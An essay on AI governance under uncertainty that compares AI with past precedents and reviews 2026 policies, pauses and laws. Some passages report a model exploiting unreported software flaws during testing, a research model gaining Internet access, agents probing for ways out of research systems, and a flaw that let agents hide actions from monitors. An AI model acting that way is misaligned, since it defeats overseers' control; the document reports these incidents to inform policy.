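University biologists observed the pause, as far as anyone knows, although nobody had the legal power to enforce it. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of the scientists knew one another. In the United States, most also depended on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had little commercial reason to rush, since Genentech, the first company founded to exploit the technique, did not open until 1976.

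The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk. Riskier experiments would have to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. In June 1976, the NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants, but these did not apply to private companies.

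The NIH began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s as tests found less danger than people had feared. In one test, conducted under strict containment, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The pause had given researchers time to plan this kind of test.

We cannot tell whether the pause prevented an accident. No accident is known to have followed when the rules were relaxed, so the pause was probably unnecessary in hindsight. But it held up little research, because it was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment. The people who set its terms also wanted to do the research, and they left biological weapons off the agenda at Asilomar. The Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme at about the same time to use genetic engineering for weapons, which no appeal to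 fellow scientists could have stopped.

### Controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until 1996, US export rules classed strong encryption software as a weapon, so companies could generally sell only weakened versions abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. Officials feared that police and intelligence agencies would otherwise be unable to read the messages of criminals and foreign governments. They also proposed building a "backdoor" into encryption that would always let the government read private messages.

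A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. That was too few to be secure by 1995, when Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 computers to break a message from the export version of the Netscape web browser in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so the 128-bit keys allowed inside the United States were far too strong to break this way.

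U.S. export controls could not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for about three years under the Arms Export Control Act but brought no charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters also published the program's code on paper, which anyone overseas could scan. Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that court rulings and government action eventually rolled the restrictions back, and that encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

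The controls were meant to protect national security, but they also left a weakness that put people at risk. In 2015, fifteen years after the government had lifted most of the export limits, researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites fall back on the old export-grade encryption, which was by then easy to break.

Kapoor and Narayanan use this history to argue against extraordinary controls on AI. It supports them on one point, that governments struggle to contain software once people outside their control have a copy. But the controls on encryption probably delayed the spread of strong versions, because millions of people abroad used weakened ones. If intelligence agencies prevented attacks by reading those people's messages, the evidence may still be secret, so the public record is likely to understate what the controls achieved.

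### Six vaccines and one main buyer

In May 2020, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development. It supported six candidates, two for each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer used mRNA, which carries instructions that cells follow to make a viral protein. Janssen and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to deliver such instructions. Novavax and a partnership of Sanofi and GSK made vaccines containing the protein itself. The government paid towards both development and production for most candidates. Pfizer paid for its own development but had an advance order worth $1.95 billion.

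The government also paid for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. This risked wasting money on useless doses, but building factories while trials were running could save months. The US regulator authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, about seven months after the programme began.

This result was hard to predict in early 2020 because no regulator had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine. Protein vaccines had a much longer record, but Sanofi and GSK delayed theirs after a weak response in older adults, and Novavax did not get US authorisation until July 2022. If officials had funded only the most established technology, Americans might have waited much longer for a vaccine, although the two protein projects might have moved faster with all the money.

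The candidates also shared risks. Two of the vaccines used a harmless virus, and doctors linked both to a rare and dangerous clotting disorder. A country that had bought only those two would have had less protection against a bad outcome than if their risks had been unrelated. All six candidates targeted the coronavirus's spike protein, so the whole programme could have failed if that had been the wrong target.

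Warp Speed shows that a single government can pursue a variety of approaches and still require a strict test before release. The government chose the vaccine candidates and paid most of the bills. It could pair the candidates deliberately and arrange similar trials, so that people could compare the results. A single regulator then decided which vaccines Americans could use, after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers.

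Researchers have tried many kinds of HIV vaccine since the 1980s, but no regulator has licensed one. People who want a "Warp Speed" for some other problem seldom mention this example. Parallel attempts produced a COVID-19 vaccine quickly partly because methods that were nearly ready turned out to work.

### What a handful of cases can establish

One well-documented case can refute a general claim. Asilomar shows that competing scientists can stop promising work for a time, and the Japanese case shows that a safety measure can kill people. But neither shows how often such things happen, and the cases that reach public debate are not a random sample. A libertarian think tank publicised the deaths in Japan, and an environmental agency collected the ignored warnings. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some companies promote stories of needless regulation as a strategy. They may be right about some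 stories, but each has to be judged on its own evidence.

Some regulatory mistakes are also easier to overlook than others, and people disagree about which kind. The European Environment Agency observes that prevention usually imposes immediate costs on identifiable people, while the harm from failing to act comes later and is spread more widely. A company knows what a new rule costs it, but a worker who breathes asbestos may not fall ill for decades. This difference would lead governments to regulate too little.

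For medicines, the pressure can instead favour caution. The US National Academies describe risk analysts who believe that a false assurance of safety is far worse than a false alarm. Patients harmed by an approved drug can also sue, and the swine flu programme led to more than 4,100 lawsuits. But a patient who died waiting for a better drug may never have heard of it. Similarly, no death certificate in Japan would have given energy saving as the cause, and researchers could find those deaths only in the statistics.

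Survival also distorts the record. If each major new technology had a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation, civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred of them, compared with 99 per cent if the risk from each were 0.01 per cent. Our survival therefore seems to favour the lower estimate by 2.7 to 1, but someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 27 per cent.

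Even that may overstate the evidence for the safer theory, since nobody could have lived to record the opposite result. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010 and argued that it makes us underestimate the frequency of disasters that could have prevented our existence. Philosophers disagree about how far to correct for it. Near misses and smaller accidents are more useful evidence because people survive to count them, but they help only if their causes are similar to those of large disasters.

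### Where the comparisons with AI break down

People can copy an open-weight AI model for almost nothing, as they copied the encryption program PGP. But one programmer wrote PGP at home, whereas training the most advanced models takes large data centres that governments can find. The failure of export controls on encryption is therefore much better evidence about whether governments can recall a published model than about whether they can limit the training of a new one.

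Asbestos is a poor precedent for the copying of AI systems, because every tonne had to come from a mine and a government could stop imports at the port. The pause in recombinant DNA research is a closer precedent, because its organisers also feared something that could multiply by itself. They could ask researchers to use bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, but nobody has an equally reliable way to disable a capable AI system that escapes.

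The speed of AI development is a reason not to rely on another Asilomar. Scientists took seven months to replace their pause with agreed safeguards, and the NIH took another sixteen to issue its rules. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so if an AI company paused for seven months, others could release a model with the same abilities before the pause ended. AI's harms can also appear faster. People would notice a large cyberattack within days, so governments would not have to wait 50 years for evidence as they did with asbestos. But a slow loss of skills among people who rely on AI might go unnoticed for a long time.

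Because AI has so many uses, a mistaken restriction could also do more harm than most of the false alarms did. Hansen and Tickner note that having alternatives limited the harm from needless caution. When regulators held back food irradiation, for example, producers could still make food safer through better hygiene. No single substitute could replace AI in medicine, programming and teaching. Electricity is a closer comparison, since the deaths in Japan happened because people used less heating and air conditioning, which people worried about reactor safety could easily forget.

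Japan's shutdown took away electricity that people already depended on, whereas a pause on training would leave existing AI models running. A rule that withdrew AI tools from hospitals that had reorganised their work around them would be much more like the Japanese shutdown.

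## How do current AI policies handle the uncertainty?

Earlier technologies are only a rough guide to AI, so we have to judge today's AI policies largely by their design. Under deep uncertainty, a good policy would produce knowledge, leave room to change course, let somebody stop a dangerous step, and take effect soon enough if AI advances quickly. None of the policies in use or under discussion in December 2026 does all four well.

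### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". Governments would avoid strict rules for now but quickly build the ability to regulate well later, which gives them option value. The strategy depends on four assumptions:

1. Developers may well build transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm will follow, or how best to govern them.
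3. A technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they cannot wait until the systems exist.

The fourth assumption is the reason to start now, but it also limits what the strategy can achieve. If a capable agency takes three years to build, a government that started in January 2027 would be ready by 2030. That is before the general AI system that Metaculus forecasters expected in 2032, but too late for the superhuman AI researcher that the AI Futures Project expects in 2027.

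Most of the measures would gather information about AI safety. Developers would report test results and security precautions to a government agency and publish the less sensitive parts. Auditors would check the reports, and the law would protect employees who warned the government of a serious danger, even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would also test models themselves and hire many more experts. Reporting need not take companies much work. Under a rule proposed by the Biden administration, about five companies would each have had to send the government roughly one email every few months.

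The Biden rule was also easy to reverse. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, and the government abandoned the rule. This kind of policy can be too easy to undo, because officials gain little experience from a reporting duty that disappears with each change of president.

Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models the rules cover. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature could have passed a new bill.

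### Is almost any public spending worthwhile?

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on such measures. They argue that a measure with only a 5 per cent chance of helping with the most important invention in history would justify its cost a thousand times over.

Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of working. It breaks even if success is worth $20 billion, the value of reducing the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Many measures might achieve that, but one that reduced the risk by only 0.01 percentage points if it worked would return just $50 million on average. To repay its cost a thousand times over, the measure would have to be worth $20 trillion if it worked, twice the cost of the entire catastrophe. The claim of a thousandfold return therefore holds only if the catastrophe is much larger, such as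 extinction, or the measure is much cheaper.

The calculation also leaves out any harm a failed policy might do beyond wasting money. Suppose a new security standard had a 5 per cent chance of preventing $100 billion in damage and a 10 per cent chance of causing $60 billion in damage by keeping useful AI from defenders. On average it would do $1 billion more harm than good, before counting the cost of running it. Winter and Bullock warn governments against counterproductive measures, so their argument applies only to measures that can do little harm.

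Even then, the main limit may be experts' time rather than money. Winter and Bullock note that AI companies can pay experts many times what governments do. Time an expert spends on a useless project is lost to better ones, so governments would still have to decide which measures matter most.

### Does new state capacity concentrate authority?

A government that can oversee AI companies may also be able to control them for its own ends. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because of this danger. They think the US Department of War appears to have punished Anthropic over a contract negotiation by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. One of their remedies is a law that would let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

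They also rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. In the United States this means Congress and the White House, but White House supervision doesn't protect against a president who wants to abuse the agencies' powers.

Some kinds of capacity are safer than others. Anyone can read published test results, including the government's critics, but only the agency that receives confidential reports can see them. Winter and Bullock want that agency to be federal because most states cannot handle such sensitive information securely. If the same agency also decided which companies the rules covered, it could single out a company that had offended the president. New capacity concentrates authority much less if Congress, the courts and independent auditors can examine the same evidence and overrule the agency.

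### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated ability, so they don't depend on forecasts of when that will happen. The safeguards take effect early if progress is fast, and the threshold imposes little burden if progress is slow. This works only if tests can still detect the ability as models improve.

When OpenAI assessed Astra, the model got a perfect score on a benchmark that measures whether it can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it replaced the benchmark with a test based on flaws that had become public more recently. The new test used 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

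OpenAI tightened its security 25 days before it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. If it had waited for proof, Astra would have spent those days under weaker controls. But reaching the threshold did not prevent the release, because OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are good enough. An internal advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026), but neither is independent of OpenAI.

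A company can also change its own policy. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the February 2026 version of the policy dropped this promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners. It would also limit how long a leader could pause, since a company three months ahead would lose its lead after a three-month pause if its rival kept going.

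The new policy puts more weight on published goals. One was for Anthropic to use its own methods to find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as hundreds of outsiders had. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The work produced useful knowledge, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged the result.

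Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses to thresholds in their RAND report. The Astra case gives some support to this advice, since OpenAI used its judgement to act before the evidence was conclusive. But a company under commercial pressure could also use its judgement to explain away a warning.

Automatic responses are easiest to defend when they are brief and can be reversed with little loss. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one such rule. When the company's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks.

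OpenAI now also favours a stricter test for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.) The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as in the strong precautionary principle. But OpenAI concedes that it will be hard to make such documents as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of ability.

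### Slowing down without stopping

In a statement they signed in July 2026, the leading AI laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

On 12 September, Amodei responded to this problem with a three-step plan, which he restates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments would work with the industry to control the pace of development. The United States would also seek cooperation with China on safety, while keeping its export controls. Berkowitz reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

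OpenAI had already paused some of its work by then, and both companies slowed down again in the autumn.

| Company | What it held back | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same events |
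| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited access to the Internet |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | From November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

The September pause delayed training, but it also revealed flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI found them by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. Programmers had corrected the underlying error in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version.

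OpenAI could have run these tests without pausing, but its models would have kept working behind the faulty barriers. In an outside pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety, found other weaknesses, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

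Anthropic's delay is the better example of acting early. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei could extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

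Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half its lead. He puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months, so the same delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped at news of the delay, 11 days after their stock market debut. If investors often reacted this way, companies would have less to fear from slowing down than they say. But one rise in a share price is weak evidence, and Amodei himself describes the delays as costly.

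Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. The wait is meant to help prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. A fixed wait slows development most when progress is fastest. If each new model takes 120 days to develop, waiting 14 days makes the cycle about 12 per cent longer, but if AI shortened development to 30 days, the cycle would become about 47 per cent longer. Even so, 14 days may be too few to find a well-hidden fault.

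All these pauses were voluntary, so the companies could end them at any time. Amodei wants legislation under which, according to Mathur, regulators could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

### Safety agreement or cartel?

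When competitors agree to slow down, customers may suspect that they are protecting their profits. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or innovation. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement, and that legal exemptions offer only partial protection.

In September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the alleged agreement, arguing that it would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but object to leaving this to what their lawyer calls "private self-serving agreements". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

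Higher profits would not show whether a safety agreement is a cartel, because an honest agreement would raise profits too. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each expected to end up with 10 if both cut corners and 50 if both were careful. The terms of an agreement are better evidence. An agreement that delayed only the most dangerous training, and that newcomers could join and outsiders could check, would look much less like a cartel than one that delayed ordinary products or kept rivals out.

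Chinese critics doubt that newcomers would be welcome. According to Tom's Hardware, China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that has written its rules before announcing the guest list. The objection matters for safety as well as fairness, because an agreement among American companies would not stop a Chinese developer from catching up.

The companies can avoid much of the legal risk. Each can pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and Altman says OpenAI does not need an antitrust exemption to begin. A government could also set the pace by law, so the companies would not have to agree on one. The industry might then try to influence the law, but voters and courts could challenge the law.

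### Laws that mainly require information

Governments have so far done more to learn about advanced AI than to restrict it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a code of practice asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to write a safety framework and report on how each model follows that framework. Some of these documents go to a regulator, the European AI Office. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish their safety policies. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

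Winter and Bullock approve of these laws because they inform later decisions and impose little burden. But SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. An engineer on another team who noticed such a risk would have to rely on more general laws that protect people who report illegal acts, but in a largely unregulated industry, a dangerous act may be legal.

A published safety policy can embarrass a company that ignores it, but it does not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can go further and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. These measures could work for a model that runs on the company's own computers, but they would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already copied.

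Some parts of the AI Act are easier to adapt than others. The AI Office has considerable discretion over which models pose a systemic risk, but the Act fixes the rule that duties apply to models rather than companies. When a company modifies an existing model, it is often unclear whether the result counts as a new model with its own duties. Developers now modify their models constantly, so this uncertainty matters more than legislators may have expected.

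### One national rule or many state trials?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, but politicians had argued for more than a year over whether to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later proposal in the House of Representatives.

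Even without passing a law, the federal government can stop a state from trying its own approach to AI. Utah's HB 286 would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a state House committee passed it without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to a state Senate leader to oppose the bill, which died in the Senate.

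The main federal bill is now the FRONTIER Act. As introduced in July 2026, it would have barred states from placing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, leaving stricter state laws in force.

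*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose results can guide Congress. He opposed a three-year freeze on state laws because three years is "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. Some states, for example, require websites to check users' ages but limit the personal information they may use to do so.

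Schruers' group also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions, so it mostly shows how valuable national rules would be if state laws greatly slowed adoption.

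The argument for states as laboratories is stronger for some rules than for others. If one state restricts AI chatbots for children and its neighbour doesn't, researchers can compare the children in the two states. They cannot do this with a rule about how developers train a model, because a company normally trains one model for the whole country. If a California rule made that model safer, people in Texas would use the safer model too, and researchers would have no state left for comparison. States can still learn from one another how to write such a rule and what it costs to follow.

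A national model also gives the strictest state great influence. Suppose each of the 50 states has an independent 5 per cent chance of adopting a particular rule for developers, and companies follow the strictest rule everywhere. The chance that at least one state adopts the rule, and that it therefore applies nationwide, is 92 per cent. This is a good safeguard if the rule is necessary and Congress neglects to act, but if the rule is harmful, one state's mistake affects the whole country. A federal floor keeps both the benefit and the danger, while a ceiling leaves the decision to Congress.

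Fiefia suggests that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control over matters such as fraud and children's safety. This division fits the evidence each kind of rule can produce, but it leaves people unprotected against catastrophic risks if Congress does nothing.

Winter and Bullock argue that Congress should override state AI laws only after deciding what should replace them. Congress passed just 27 laws in 2023, so they expect that a broad ban on state regulation would be hard to reverse and that federal rules would be slow to follow. AI might have advanced a long way by the time Congress noticed the gap.

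### The White House accord

The Trump administration has relied on a promise instead of a law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

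The accord could take effect quickly because it did not need approval from Congress. Auditors might learn things that published safety policies leave out, although the public would benefit only if the auditors could report what they found. But the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor can warn a company about a dangerous model but cannot stop the company. The accord would therefore be least reliable when safety became very expensive, which is when the public would need it most.

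Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei has since called for measures that go further, including mandatory testing by governments or other independent bodies. A company that expects to behave well anyway has a commercial reason to want such rules, because they would also bind its less careful rivals.

### A single project or a halt

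Some people think no set of national rules would be enough. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that only one secure international organisation be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban such work everywhere else but still allow narrower kinds of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects a national version, in which the US government bars private companies from the work and spends trillions of dollars on its own project, perhaps starting in 2027 or 2028.

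A single project would end the race among its members and leave fewer places from which a dangerous model could escape. But it would have no rivals to check it, and in the earlier example, five developers that reliably caught one another's mistakes were safer than one working alone. It would also give its managers sole control of the most powerful AI. Member states could reduce that danger by giving several of them a veto over each new stage, but a national project like Aschenbrenner's would lack this protection and would not stop other countries.

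A treaty that halted development would leave nobody with such a system to abuse. Researchers could still study existing models, but could not learn how more capable ones would behave. A halt is reversible in principle, though lifting it could be dangerous. Suppose the computing power a given budget buys doubles every year during a five-year halt. The first country to leave the treaty could then train a model with 32 times as much computing power for the same money, and could skip the smaller steps that might have revealed problems. A treaty that also limited chip production would reduce this jump.

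The greatest weakness of both proposals is timing. Governments would have to agree on who could inspect data centres, how to punish violations and who would share in the benefits, and any country able to build advanced AI could block either plan by refusing to join. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, governments may have only months to reach an agreement. So far, the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes as a first step. The hotline could help each government learn about accidents in the other country, but neither could use it to make the other stop building advanced AI.
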